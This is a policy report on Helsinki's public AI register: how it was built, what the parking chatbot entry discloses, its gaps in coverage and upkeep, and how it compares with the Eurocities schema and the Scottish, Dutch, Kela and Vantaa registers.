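# Helsinki's public AI register and the transparency of AI in Finnish public administration

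## How Helsinki's AI register was made and what an entry says

An AI register is a public list of the AI systems an organisation uses, with a description of each. Helsinki opened one as a website on 28 September 2020, and Amsterdam opened its own, called an algorithm register, on the same day. The Finnish company Saidot built both. Wray (2020) reported in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* that they were probably the first in the world. This was two years before ChatGPT made generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, sound or code) an everyday tool, and the systems on Helsinki's list were older, simpler kinds, mostly customer service chatbots.

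The registers were created because residents had no way of finding out which algorithms their city used on them. Maya Murad (2021), in *Beyond the "Black Box"*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observed that citizens often do not know that the systems they deal with exist. People who do not know about a system cannot ask how it works or object to what it does. In 2017, New York set up a task force to document and assess the city's algorithms. VentureBeat recounted at the time of the Helsinki launch that members of the task force later complained that they could not get information about the algorithms city agencies used. Algorithms in government also drew bad publicity in 2020, when a Dutch court ordered officials to stop using a system called SyRI and pupils in Britain protested against an algorithm that set their exam grades.

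### The launch

The two cities announced their registers at the Next Generation Internet Policy Summit, a conference that the European Commission and the city of Amsterdam helped to organise. Both websites were beta versions, open to comment. Helsinki's mayor, Jan Vapaavuori, spoke mainly about services. Teivainen's *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch world's first open AI registers* quotes his statement that AI could make them available "anywhere and at any time". Pasi Rautio, the project manager who led the city's work on data and AI, explained the reason for the register to Wray. He said that Helsinki could use AI widely only if it kept residents' trust, and that the city wanted to earn that trust through openness.

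Helsinki's register began with five systems, listed by name in Katia B.'s *Amsterdam and Helsinki Launch Algorithm and AI Register*. Four were chatbots. One answered questions about parking, one (NeRo) served the maternity clinics, one served the health centres, and one (Obotti) recommended books at Oodi, the central library. The fifth, the city library's stock system, tracks about 1.8 million items and helps staff distribute them among the branches. It handles no personal data about borrowers, according to the register's overview page, the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki*.

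Amsterdam's register began with three systems. The Next Web (2020) described them as automated parking control, a tool that analyses residents' reports of problems in public space, and an algorithm that calculates how likely a home is to be an illegal holiday rental. Two of the three help the city catch people breaking rules. Helsinki's five answered questions, suggested books or moved books between libraries. It is hard to imagine a resident losing a home or a benefit because of any of them, so Helsinki's list was a fairly easy first test of a public AI register.

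The registers were also short. DataEthics.eu's *Building Trustworthy AI in Cities With Public AI Registers* reported that they listed eight systems, while the two cities had more than thirty AI projects under way. Some of those projects may have been pilots that residents had not yet encountered. The cities said they would add more systems that autumn, but chatbots still made up most of Helsinki's list in September 2026.

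### The design

*Public AI Registers*, a 2020 white paper, explains the thinking behind the registers. Amsterdam Smart City, an innovation platform, lists Linda van de Fliert, Pasi Rautio and Meeri Haataja as the paper's authors. Haataja was Saidot's founder and chief executive.

In the summary on openresearch.amsterdam, they define a register as a "standardised, searchable and archivable" way to document the decisions and assumptions people make while developing, introducing, managing and finally dismantling an algorithm. This is much more ambitious than a list, because readers could see why officials chose a system, how they changed it and why they gave it up. The authors wanted the register to serve public debate, independent auditors and individual citizens, and they wanted governments to include all their algorithmic systems.

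Saidot supplied the platform for both registers. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi thought the partnership sensible because city administrators know their services well but often lack the technical skill to turn that knowledge into something the public can use. Saidot also had a commercial interest in the idea. The white paper invited any government organisation to adopt the framework, and KDnuggets, in *AI registers* (2020), knew of no other vendor in the field.

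An entry, the description of one system, has two layers. The first is a short overview in everyday language, with contact details. Below it come five headings that open when the reader clicks on them, so that someone who only wants to know what a chatbot is for need not scroll past a paragraph on data centres. These headings are the same from system to system and make up the register's schema, the fixed set of fields that every entry has to fill in. They follow the white paper's list of things a government should disclose fairly closely:

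| What the white paper wants disclosed | Where it goes in a Helsinki entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and impacts | Overview |
| Accountability | Contact information: department, contact person, outside suppliers |
| Datasets | Datasets: the main data sources, their content and their use |
| Data processing | Data processing: the system's operating logic and its models |
| Non-discrimination | Non-discrimination: how the service promotes equality among its users |
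| Human oversight | Human oversight while the service is in use |
| Risks and their mitigation | Risk management: the risks and how the city handles them |
| Explainability | No heading of its own |

The missing heading matters little for a chatbot that gives parking advice, but it would matter more for a system that scored or ranked people, because a resident would want to know why it produced a particular result.

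The organisation that uses a system writes its own entry. Van de Fliert, Rautio and Haataja expected it to do this with its technology suppliers, which the city can hardly avoid for outside software because the supplier knows things about the model that the city does not. DataEthics.eu saw a benefit for civil servants, because teams that have to fill in the same fields for every project end up with consistent documentation. However, the schema has no field for an outside reviewer's findings, so readers get the city's description of its own system. Seven cities later drew on Helsinki's and Amsterdam's experience to write a shared European schema, according to the Public Buyers Community, a European Commission forum for public procurement.

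In *Get to know AI Register*, the page that introduces the site, the City of Helsinki invites residents to give feedback and so "participate in building human-centred AI". At the foot of the parking chatbot's entry, the city asks only whether the information was useful. Residents with something to say about the chatbot itself would do better to use the department's e-mail address or telephone number, which the entry also gives. Floridi pointed out that feedback of this kind comes after the city has already decided to have a system and put it into service.

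### One entry, field by field

The City of Helsinki's *Parking chatbot* is one of the five original systems, and its entry shows what the schema yields in practice.

**Overview and contacts.** The chatbot on the city's parking website answers questions from residents and visitors. The city says it should get people to the right information faster than searching the website, and that it lets the city try out new technology in its parking services. The entry lists the Urban Environment Division as the responsible department, a named contact person, and IBM as the outside supplier.

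**Data processing.** The chatbot runs on Watson Assistant, an IBM cloud service hosted in a data centre in Frankfurt. When a driver types a question, a machine learning model identifies the topic, and the chatbot follows a dialogue path that people have prepared for it. If the answer depends on location, the chatbot can use the city's map data and, with the driver's consent, the driver's location. If it has no answer, the driver can ask for a member of staff, who takes over the conversation.

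This makes it a rule-based chatbot, which picks from answers and dialogue paths written by people and does not compose its own text. It uses machine learning to recognise the question. Such a chatbot can mistake one topic for another or give an answer that staff have forgotten to update, but it cannot make up a parking rule.

The same field also covers performance. The city records the share of questions the chatbot answers correctly and collects customer feedback. The entry gives no results from either, so residents cannot tell from the entry how accurate the chatbot is.

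**Datasets.** The entry lists three sources of data:

- Sample questions, which the developers collected from the city's own service experts and which stand for what people ask in practice. The model learns from them, and the developers also use some of them to test it. They contain no personal data.
- Logs of past conversations. The development team reads these regularly to find topics where the chatbot does badly, then adds sample questions or new dialogue paths. The city deletes the logs after six months and keeps the usage statistics.
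- The city's map service, which supplies addresses, coordinates, parking meter data and the boundaries of payment zones and residents' parking areas.

Only the map service has a link, so an outsider who wanted to check what the model was trained on would have to ask the city for the sample questions.

The **non-discrimination** field is three sentences long. The chatbot works in Finnish, Swedish and English but does not correct spelling mistakes, which the city admits may make it harder for non-native speakers to use. Misspellings matter because the model identifies a topic only from the typed words. The city deserves credit for naming the group its service may fail, but it does not estimate how often that happens.

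**Human oversight.** The chatbot compiles the topics it could not answer and passes them to the city's experts, who write new dialogue paths. The experts also review feedback, logs and statistics. Nobody checks an answer before the driver reads it, which seems reasonable for parking advice but would be a more serious matter in a health service. Standard fields make entries easy to compare, but they also make it easy to paste the same text into several entries. Whole sentences from this description also appear in the entry for another system, the City of Helsinki's *Helsinki chatbot*.

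**Risk management.** The city describes three risks. People may type in personal data that the chatbot didn't ask for, so an automatic function deletes social security numbers and e-mail addresses from the logs, and staff remove what it misses. Attackers may try to overload the service, and the supplier is responsible for preventing this. The chatbot may also give wrong advice that leads a driver to park in the wrong place and pay a charge. City employees therefore monitor the dialogue paths and the information behind them, and a driver who was misled can contest the charge online, by post, by e-mail or in person. The sentence about contesting a charge is probably the most useful in the entry for an ordinary resident, but it is in the last of the five folded sections.

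A patient reader can thus learn roughly how the chatbot works, whose software it is, what happens to the conversation and what to do about bad advice. Besides the accuracy figures, the entry omits the system's price, the number of people who use it and the number of drivers who have contested a charge because of it. It is also undated, so readers cannot tell whether the description is from 2020 or from last month. The overview mentions the driver's consent to share their location, but neither the datasets field nor the risk field explains what the city or IBM does with that information afterwards. An auditor would want most of these details, but the accuracy figure alone would help a driver considerably in deciding whether to trust the chatbot.

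### A voluntary list

No rule required Helsinki's departments to register their systems. Haataja told the AI newsletter The Batch, for its report *Transparency for Smart Cities*, that government agencies were taking part voluntarily "for now", to build and keep citizens' trust. The Batch concluded that the registers would not be comprehensive. Both cities intended to refine the rules for registration after hearing from users.

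A spokesperson told The Batch that Helsinki also included simpler programs in the register that the public might consider AI but experts might not. This is sensible if the aim is to tell people about the machines they talk to, but it makes the register's length a poor measure of how much AI the city uses.

Helsinki has described the register as complete. The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* calls it a constantly updated window to "all of the artificial intelligence systems" in current use. But departments have no duty to report their systems, so the register is complete only if every department chooses to take part and remembers to do so.

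The city's later decisions on AI did not create a duty to register systems. The City of Helsinki's eight ethical principles for data and AI include no such obligation. They do promise to communicate as openly as possible about where and how the city uses data and AI, and to assign each AI service a responsible party whom customers can contact. Mikko Niemi, a data scientist for the city, told Wray (2023), in *Helsinki commits to explainable AI and human oversight*, that Helsinki had also drawn up a contract element for AI systems, but that other processes for monitoring and upholding the principles were "not fully formulated". In March 2024 the city's chief administrative officer set up a working group to prepare city-wide principles, guidance and risk assessment for AI, in readiness for the European Union's AI Act. The decision, the City of Helsinki's *Kaupunginkanslian tekoälytyöryhmän asettaminen*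 (2024), gives the group a term lasting until the end of 2026 and does not mention the register.

It is also unclear who maintains the register as a whole. Each entry lists a department and contact details, but the city's introduction to the site names no office in charge of it. If a department replaces its chatbot or switches it off, the public description will be accurate only if someone there remembers to update it.

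## What the register lists six years on, and the dispute over its worth

By September 2026, six years after its launch, Helsinki's register had grown from five entries to nine. The city's English-language list consisted of eight chatbots and the library stock system. One of the chatbots had closed, so eight of the listed systems were still working, three more than at launch.

| Entry | What it is for | How the city describes its workings | On the 2020 list? |
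|---|---|---|---|
| Parking chatbot | Questions about parking | Rule-based | Yes |
| Obotti | Book recommendations at the central library | Analyses the wording of a request to find the reader's interests | Yes |
| Library stock system | Spreading the collection among the branches | Radio tags on the books, with rules and parameters that librarians control | Yes |
| Hester | Health and social services | Rule-based | Covers two chatbots from that list |
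| Into | Advice for people moving to the capital region from abroad | Rule-based | No |
| Rental apartment search chatbot | Questions about finding housing | Rule-based | No |
| Summer job voucher chatbot | Applying for and using the vouchers | Trained on data from customer service | No |
| Talbotti | Invoicing and financial management | Learns from data collected in customer service | No |
| Urho | Outdoor activities and sports facilities | Rule-based; no longer in use | No |

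The city calls five of the chatbots rule-based, and no entry mentions generative AI. A reader relying only on the register would conclude that Helsinki does not use tools like ChatGPT.

The register no longer lists two of its original chatbots, NeRo for the maternity clinics and the health centre chatbot. IPSO's *City of Helsinki AI Register*, a page in an online catalogue, recorded them as separate services in 2021. Hester now covers both services. It combines several knowledge bases, so a parent at a maternity clinic and a patient at a health station get the same answer to the same question. It also serves older people, young people and adults who need social services, and its topics include mental health, housing and making a living. Users can move to a live chat, where staff can write some sick leave certificates and laboratory referrals. Hester is by far the most sensitive system on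 the list, because people will tell it more private things than they would tell a parking chatbot.

### Upkeep

The register is still being updated. In August 2025, the full entry for the City of Helsinki's outdoor recreation chatbot, *Outdoors chatbot Urho*, had no notice of closure. By September 2026, the overview page had two, but the old description between them still said the chatbot "is in use on the Sports and Recreation websites". The city gives neither a date nor a reason for closing it. Both would interest other cities thinking of buying a chatbot, and the 2020 white paper recommended that registers record this kind of decision.

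Other passages are out of date. The library introduced its stock system in May 2019, and seven years later the entry still describes it as "in the deployment phase". The system already lets most of the collection move freely between branches, so probably nobody has revised the sentence. The City of Helsinki's parking entry lists three languages, then states that the service has not yet expanded to new language versions. The same sentence appears in Urho's entry, where it made sense because Urho worked only in Finnish.

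The website has had even less attention than the entries. The City of Helsinki's *Accessibility statement* dates from September 2020, and the city had not replaced it by July 2026. It lists more than a dozen faults. One is that screen readers do not announce whether a folded section is open or closed, and the information on datasets, oversight and risks is all in folded sections. The city promised to correct the faults with a system update and to revise the statement when the site changed. Either blind readers have had the same trouble for nearly six years or the statement is out of date. The statement names the City Executive Office as the site's administrator.

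*Helsinki*, a Mayors of Europe article praising the city's AI governance, calls the register "updated, audited, and designed to foster dialogue". The updates are patchy, however, and although an outside specialist examined the website's accessibility in 2020, that was not an audit of the chatbots.

### What the list leaves out

In 2020, Cities for Digital Rights' *AI as Public Service* predicted that both registers would expand to include all the cities' algorithms. The City of Helsinki's publicity implies that this has already happened.

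Pasi Rautio was franker in an interview from around the time Eurocities announced a shared schema in *Nine cities set standards for the transparent use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the interview, which the Public Buyers Community republished, he said that Helsinki has almost 40,000 staff and many projects, and does not know whether it has registered all its algorithms. He added that the definition of AI was still an open question, so it was also unclear what belonged in the register. The city responded by creating specialist teams for AI and for data and analytics. Colleagues who start on something that might involve AI are now much more likely to work with those teams, who know to register it.

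The list shows the trouble with defining AI. It includes the library system, although nothing in that system's overview, which describes radio tags, shelf-filling levels and rules, sounds like machine learning. Microsoft Copilot, a generative AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Teams, is not on the list.

The City of Helsinki tested Copilot with 1,000 employees from January to October 2024 (Payne, *Helsinki trials AI Copilot*, 2024). The city excluded teams that process personal data or deal directly with residents, because legal and data protection questions were still open, and it ruled out using AI in recruitment. Tomas Lehtinen, the city's head of data, presented the trial to the public and also chairs the city's working group on AI, so its specialists almost certainly knew about Copilot. A list of current systems could properly omit a trial that had ended, but the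 list is incomplete if staff still use Copilot.

There is weaker evidence of other AI that the register does not list. The city's own auditors first tried AI in 2024 and were preparing to use it more widely, according to the City of Helsinki Audit Department's annual report, *Toimintakertomus 2024* (2025). Aalto University's *Participatory research to improve artificial intelligence based public sector services* mentions a research clinic that the city hosted with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in 2021, on how to oversee AI in Helsinki's vocational education. The register has no entry for education.

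The city also began a programme of quick experiments in 2019. Wray's *In Helsinki, experimentation brings AI to life* describes how employees get up to €10,000 to test an idea for three months, usually in two rounds of about ten projects a year. The city was taking forward an algorithm that recommends events and services, and a tool that analyses the text of residents' feedback. It was also adopting software robots, programs that repeat routine clerical steps, for jobs such as managing student placements. None of these is on the register. Some may never have reached regular use, and a software robot counts as AI only on a generous definition. But the feedback tool would count on almost any definition, and residents have an obvious interest in knowing about it.

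The city may intend the register only for services that residents use directly. Its overview page describes AI "as part of our city services", which could be read to exclude office software. But the city doesn't apply that limit consistently, since the register includes the library stock system, which residents never see, and Talbotti, which advises city employees as well as residents. By contrast, Kela (2026), Finland's Social Insurance Institution, lists all the AI applications it uses in its own register, including staff assistants.

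Helsinki does not appear to have published visitor numbers for its register or a count of the comments it has received, so there is no way to tell how many people read it or whether it has affected anyone's trust. Rautio mainly wanted the register to protect the trust that Finns already have in the public sector. A register that few people read might still do that, because the city could show it to anyone who asks, but only if it is complete.

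### Floridi and his critics

Luciano Floridi thought that readership hardly mattered. In a 2020 essay published within a month of the launch, he argued that the mere possibility of being watched improves how officials use AI. He also saw the registers as a model because they showed AI as ordinary technology for parking and maintenance reports rather than science fiction. He wanted cities to offer AI as a utility, under the same good practices as their other services. He expected registers to spread easily, since a city can add systems one at a time and other cities can copy the format. But he doubted that openness alone would produce trust, and also wanted accountability and an earlier say for residents.

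Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, replied that he was romanticising the registers. They had both done doctoral fieldwork in the Netherlands, and wanted to judge a register by what it left out. Amsterdam's covered only systems that the municipality itself ran. It listed an experiment in monitoring crowds, but not the police trials of facial recognition in the same places, or private companies' scanning cars. Neither city's register included AI for welfare or law enforcement, where the worst harms had occurred. The Dutch tax office, relying on automated systems, had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Cath and Jansen thought it unlikely that a voluntary register would ever include such sensitive systems.

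They also objected that the city lists a system only after putting it into use, without first asking whether it needs the system at all. In their view, a public list of benign tools also makes government AI in general look normal. They called this "ethics theater", by analogy with security checks that reassure travellers without protecting them. Floridi's watchers are a small group of overburdened experts, campaigners and journalists, whose work often fails to hold anyone to account.

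Nearly all of Cath and Jansen's evidence is Dutch, and some of it applies to Helsinki better than the rest. Their point about other bodies also holds for Helsinki, since a city register will not cover what the police or Kela do. But Helsinki has its own division for health care, social services and rescue, so a complete municipal register would cover much that matters to people. They name no Helsinki system comparable to the Dutch fraud detection systems. The unlisted AI mentioned in the city's own documents is mostly office software and small experiments.

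The objection to timing also holds, but it matters little for the systems now on the list, since the city can close a parking chatbot, for example, if it turns out badly. It would matter much more for a system that Helsinki is planning. The City of Helsinki's *Kutsu markkinavuoropuheluun* (April 2026), an invitation to suppliers, described vehicle-mounted cameras that would read number plates in traffic and identify cars parked wrongly, without payment or for too long. The city might also use the cameras to support towing and to collect data on parking behaviour. It will not call for tenders before 2027.

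Amsterdam's register included automated parking control from the first day. These cameras would be the first system in Helsinki's register that helps to penalise people. Helsinki has asked suppliers to comment on its plans, and listing the cameras now, before it settles the specification, would let residents comment too.

The charge of making contested technology look normal fits Helsinki least well, because hardly anyone objects to a chatbot that recommends novels. A milder version does apply, because the register could easily give readers too narrow a view of municipal AI. In its introduction to the register, the City of Helsinki says that AI can identify objects or people and make traffic control more efficient, but every entry except the library system is a chatbot.

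Cath and Jansen noticed that Amsterdam removed two entries from its list during 2021, including the crowd monitor, and it was unclear why. Helsinki handled this small matter better by leaving Urho in place with a notice, although the 2026 list has no such notice for NeRo or the health centre chatbot.

### Who learns anything from a register

The best evidence on this comes from a Utrecht University paper, *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023). It presents interim results from an analysis of five registers and 20 interviews: six with responsible managers, seven with oversight authorities and seven with watchdog groups. The interviewees complained that registers had no clear goal, no particular audience and nobody checking them. One recalled that the original aim was to let citizens verify that algorithms did not discriminate unlawfully. The aim had since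 become "more transparency", and this person could no longer say what information would achieve it. Another said that organisations wanted a register but did not commit the time to maintain it, so it became a token gesture, a description that may also fit Helsinki's library entry.

The finished study, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) in *Algorithm Registers*, draws on interviews with 27 people in the Netherlands and on 33 policy documents. It confirms that public organisations choose what to disclose and that neither watchdogs nor oversight authorities currently find the registers useful. Cath and Jansen said accountability depends on these professional readers, so the finding counts heavily against registers as a tool of outside control. The study provides no direct evidence about residents, because Nieuwenhuizen interviewed only the people who make registers and the professionals who might use them.

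She did find a benefit inside the organisations, which she calls a potential disciplining effect. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, explain that having to register a system makes an official consider whether it is justified, what its legal basis is and how to manage its risks. One of the Utrecht interviewees gave an explanation closer to Floridi's, that registers let people see whether civil servants are doing their job properly. Whichever explanation is right, the support for Floridi is modest, because it comes from interviews and not from a comparison of systems before and after registration.

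The effect may be weaker in Helsinki because the schema has no heading for legal basis, so officials can complete an entry without considering it.

In their own study, Peljto and colleagues checked whether registers contain what they should. They turned the requirements in a 2025 proposal for a national German register into checklists and applied them to two existing platforms, one covering AI in German public administration and the other mainly a showcase for research and industry. They used only what any visitor can see. Both platforms did reasonably well on basic descriptions. The research platform published nothing about risks. The government platform gave each system a risk class with no further detail, and its fields for data protection assessments were empty for every system the team analysed. Neither had a proper channel for comments on individual entries. The results need some care,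 because a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights, and the team did not ask any readers what they had understood.

By this standard Helsinki's entries are respectable. The parking entry covers where the training questions came from and what a misled driver can do, which is more than the German platforms generally offer. Helsinki looks weaker on coverage. The German government platform is also voluntary, yet it grew from 46 working systems in January 2025 to 115 in May 2026, and it lists another 205 that are planned or being phased out. It serves a much larger administration, but Helsinki's register has no planned systems.

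Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, on Nieuwenhuizen's dissertation, says that no single text will suit everyone who might consult a register, because citizens, regulators, journalists and politicians need different information. A resident with a question about a sick child probably needs that information in the chat window. *Examining Transparency Requirements for AI-Based Chatbots and Websites* studied 12 chatbots and websites of Finland's wellbeing services counties, which run health and social care in most of the country outside Helsinki, and found that they did not tell users clearly about the AI. The sample did not include Hester because Helsinki is not part of a county. But a sentence about the AI at the top of Hester's chat window would reach all its users, including the many who will never hear of the register.

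## The registers and standards that came after Helsinki's

Governments in many countries have opened AI registers since 2020, but few of these have a documented link to Helsinki or Amsterdam. The strongest link is to a schema written for general use. Barcelona, Bologna, the Brussels Capital Region, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia drafted it through Eurocities, a network of more than 200 larger European cities, and announced it in January 2023. Eurocities counts nine cities because it includes Helsinki and Amsterdam, whose registers the seven used as a model.

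### The Eurocities schema

Eurocities' *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023), a slide presentation, borrows its definition of a register almost word for word from the white paper that accompanied the 2020 launch. The seven cities first agreed on what a register was for, then worked out what it had to do and which information that required. They also discussed what had gone well and badly in Helsinki and Amsterdam.

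The resulting schema is more demanding than Helsinki's. Both have fields for a system's purpose, data, risks and human oversight, but the newer one adds a risk category, the alternatives the city considered, any data protection assessment and the procedure for objecting. In *A transparent and ethical municipal register for algorithms to improve public services* (2023), Ajuntament de Barcelona also promised residents information on the legal framework. Helsinki's parking entry does explain how to contest a charge, but only because somebody chose to put that under risk management, and another department could complete every field without including it.

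Helsinki has not adopted these additions in its own public entries, which keep the 2020 headings. It is unclear which cities use the schema now. Barcelona planned to start using it in 2023, while Brussels had not yet started building a register. Rotterdam and Eindhoven publish their algorithms in the Dutch national register, which has its own standard. The schema files available in March 2023 were version 0.3.1, so the cities probably still considered the schema a draft.

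A free schema also doesn't help with the hardest job, which is finding the algorithms that city departments use. All the cities struggled with this, according to Eurocities. Paula Boet Serrano, who managed digital rights projects in Barcelona, pointed out that the cities were acting voluntarily and that a legal duty to disclose might be the next step. Scotland has since made disclosure mandatory by ministerial order, with a register from the same supplier as Helsinki's.

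### Saidot in Scotland

Saidot won a competition to design the Scottish AI Register, which opened in March 2023, according to Scottish AI Alliance's *PROGRAMME 8*. In 2024 the Scottish Government confirmed, in reply to a freedom of information request, that the company had built the register and was maintaining it. The competition cost about £237,000, and payments under the later contract had reached £97,320, according to the reply, *Scottish Artificial Intelligence (AI) register, National Strategy for Economic Transformation*.

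The two registers are also described in the same words. Living-in.EU's *Helsinki AI Register* calls Helsinki's "a window into" the city's AI systems, and *Scottish AI Register*, a page on the British government's website, opens its description of Scotland's with the same phrase. Scottish AI Playbook's *Scottish AI Register* invites visitors to learn the basics or examine systems in more detail "based on your own interests", which is also Helsinki's wording. Officials in two countries could easily arrive at the same list of fields independently, but they are unlikely to have written the same sentences that way.

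Unlike Helsinki, Scotland requires its public bodies to record their relevant AI systems, including those they are only considering or testing. On paper, this addresses Cath and Jansen's complaint that cities list a system only after they have put it into use. The Scottish Government's *Record your AI system* tells officials to fill in a template, send it to the AI policy team and keep it up to date. Officials should also check the register before developing anything, in case another body already has a similar system.

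Even after the order, the Scottish Government was still working in December 2025 to expand the register's use across Scotland, according to its *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026).

As far as anyone can tell from public documents, no other public register after 2020 runs on Saidot's software.

### Amsterdam joins a national register

Amsterdam now publishes its entries in the Dutch government's register. The register opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations, according to an audience study by the Algoritmeregister team. On 5 June 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions, 40% more than eleven months earlier, and 513 affiliated organisations, although many of the affiliated municipalities had not yet published anything. Amsterdam had 69 entries, Utrecht 45, The Hague 43, Rotterdam 28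 and Eindhoven 6.

The Dutch interior ministry explains the fields in *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), a consultation version of its publication standard. An organisation places each algorithm in one of three categories: high-risk AI systems as defined by the EU's AI Act, "impactful" algorithms, and all others. It also states whether the algorithm is in development, in use or out of use. The schema partly overlaps with both cities' schemas.

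| Field | Helsinki | Eurocities schema | Dutch standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Yes | Yes, with a risk category | Yes |
| Legal basis | No | Yes, according to Barcelona | Yes |
| Alternatives considered | No | Yes | Yes, with the pros and cons |
| Impact assessments | No | Data protection assessment | Any kind, with links to published results |
| How to object | No | Yes | No |
| Discrimination | Yes | Bias in the data | Only as an example of a risk |

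Officials must use the pros and cons field to justify the system. The ministry's guidance gives the example of a scan car, which uses cameras to check whether parking has been paid for. The car checks more vehicles in the same time and frees staff for other work. According to the sample reasoning, these benefits justify a higher chance of wrong fines because drivers can always object. Plenty of drivers would disagree, but they would know what the city had weighed. Helsinki is planning similar cameras, but its schema has no field for this reasoning.

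No Dutch law yet obliges organisations to register, so the ministry can only encourage them to complete the fields. If an organisation leaves an important field empty, the website displays "Field not filled in". On the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page, this notice appears under impact assessment for dozens of systems, including a face comparison tool that the city uses when it registers people. Helsinki's register does not flag its missing accuracy figures.

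Amsterdam's entries also cover areas that Helsinki's do not. One describes a benefit application form that can grant the benefit by automated decision, meaning that no human handles the case. Another covers Smart Check, a tool that helped staff choose which applications for income support to investigate. The city has stopped using it but still lists it. The crowd monitor whose removal puzzled Cath and Jansen appears to be listed again, under the name Public Eye and marked as out of use. Other entries cover generative AI, including the staff assistant ChatAmsterdam and a project to summarise legal opinions on residents' objections.

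Amsterdam's record now counts against Cath and Jansen's prediction that a voluntary register would leave out welfare systems, though the Dutch register is voluntary only in a narrow sense. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, passed several motions out of concern about slow progress, and the ministries promised to register at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. Helsinki has had no comparable pressure from the national level.

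There was good reason for the pressure. Open State (2024), a Dutch group that campaigns for government transparency, estimated that organisations had published only 2% of impactful government algorithms in the register's first two years. That figure depends on a guess at the total, and the register has grown since, but even if the guess was several times too high, most of the algorithms would be unpublished.

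The 2020 launch likely had some influence on the Dutch national register, since Amsterdam had run its own for two years when the national one opened. But the benefits scandal also gave the Dutch a reason to want a register, and they would quite possibly have built one without Amsterdam's example.

### Do registers resemble one another?

If later registers had followed Helsinki's and Amsterdam's, they should resemble one another. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) is the first broad study to compare them. Das and Guha searched for national registers in the summer of 2026 and found them in 17 countries, not including Finland. Three did not provide usable data. They analysed the other 14 and two international collections, a total of 8,368 records, but excluded the registers of single cities or agencies.

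They reduced the varied schemas to 23 comparable fields. Every register gives a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, and most add a description and the type of technology. Beyond that they thin out quickly:

- Only the United States has a field for appeals.
- Only the Netherlands and the United States have one for risks.
- Only France and the Netherlands have one for the legal basis.
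- Only France and the United States have one for external evaluation.

Helsinki's schema has a heading for risks, which makes it more demanding on that point than nearly all the national schemas. If other governments did copy it, they left out the risk heading, which is one of its better parts.

A register with more fields can have less complete entries. The American inventory has 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies filled in only 55% of them on average. Argentina's register has five, all complete. Helsinki's falls between the two, with a moderate number of headings and some text under each.

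Das and Guha scored the similarity of two registers by dividing the number of fields both have by the number at least one has, so identical schemas score 1. The average over all 120 pairs was 0.53, and the closest pair, Chile and Colombia, scored 0.85. Registers that opened within two years of each other averaged 0.540, against 0.504 for pairs further apart. When the researchers shuffled the opening dates at random, a gap at least that large appeared about 18% of the time, so it could easily be chance. They found no clear regional groups either.

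This is weak evidence about Helsinki in particular. The test would detect fashions, in which registers of the same age look alike. It would not detect every government copying the same early model, because registers of different ages would then be as alike as registers of the same age. The average score of about one half suggests that this did not happen. Das and Guha also point out that a government can borrow the idea of a register but design its own fields, and that two governments with the same problem can arrive at the same fields without any contact.

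Helsinki can fairly claim to have been among the first, and to have shaped the Eurocities schema and, through Saidot, the Scottish register. Claiming wider influence would require evidence about how officials elsewhere made their choices. Canada, for example, opened a federal register in November 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) lists planning, avoiding duplicate work and value for money as the reasons, all of which the government could have arrived at without Finnish influence.

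The study also suggests that even a large register can leave out many systems. The Dutch register had 1,507 records when Das and Guha collected them. A European collection of public-sector AI had 168 Dutch records, but they could match only nine of these to the national register. Differences in naming probably hid some matches, but are unlikely to have hidden most of them.

### Kela and Vantaa

Finland has no national AI register, so Finnish bodies have had to decide for themselves how to report on AI. Two have done so quite differently from Helsinki, and neither appears to have used the city's schema.

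Kela, the Social Insurance Institution, published its register in February 2026. It undertakes to include every AI system in production use, and by June it described eight uses:

- chatbots for customers, with answers that Kela's specialists have written
- transcription of recorded customer calls, for customers who request a transcript
- analysis of written customer feedback
- machine translation of documents, mainly in international and debt recovery cases
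- preparation of attachments for benefit specialists
- monitoring of information systems and network traffic for unusual behaviour
- Microsoft 365 Copilot for staff
- Digiapuri, an assistant that answers employees' questions about Microsoft programs.

Customers would recognise only the first as talking to a machine. The rest happen in the background, where a public list is most useful because people have no other way of finding out about them. Helsinki's register has no entry for feedback analysis or Copilot, although the city has tried both. In its principles for responsible AI, Kela also commits to maintaining a public list of its AI systems and their purposes, whereas Helsinki's principles commit the city only to openness in general.

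Kela's entries are much less detailed, though. Each is a few sentences long, with no standard fields for data, risks or non-discrimination and no contact person. The better ones include what a worried customer would want to know. According to the translation entry, for instance, a human always checks a translation before Kela uses it in a decision. The Copilot entry says that staff use Copilot to write, search and summarise, and that they follow Kela's data protection rules, but not whether those rules let an employee paste in a customer's file. Helsinki's parking entry has gaps too, but it is far more detailed, even though the service is far less sensitive.

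In the introduction to its register, Kela states that it uses AI "when making decisions on benefits", but none of the eight uses listed decides a claim. The closest are translation and the preparation of attachments, which help the people who decide claims. This may change, since Kela aims to use AI as much as possible in benefit decisions by 2035. If it does, the register will need far more than a few sentences on each system.

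Vantaa, Helsinki's neighbour, has addressed the question that Kela's Copilot entry leaves open. AI is one of the themes of the city's latest yearly report on how it handles personal data, *Vantaan kaupungin tietotilinpäätös 2025*. The city asked each division whether it processed personal data with AI, how many employees did so and whether anyone had assessed the risks. The divisions reported little use and named three tools: Copilot in every division, Hypergene Portfolios in finance and strategy, and Tulka-AI in employment and integration services.

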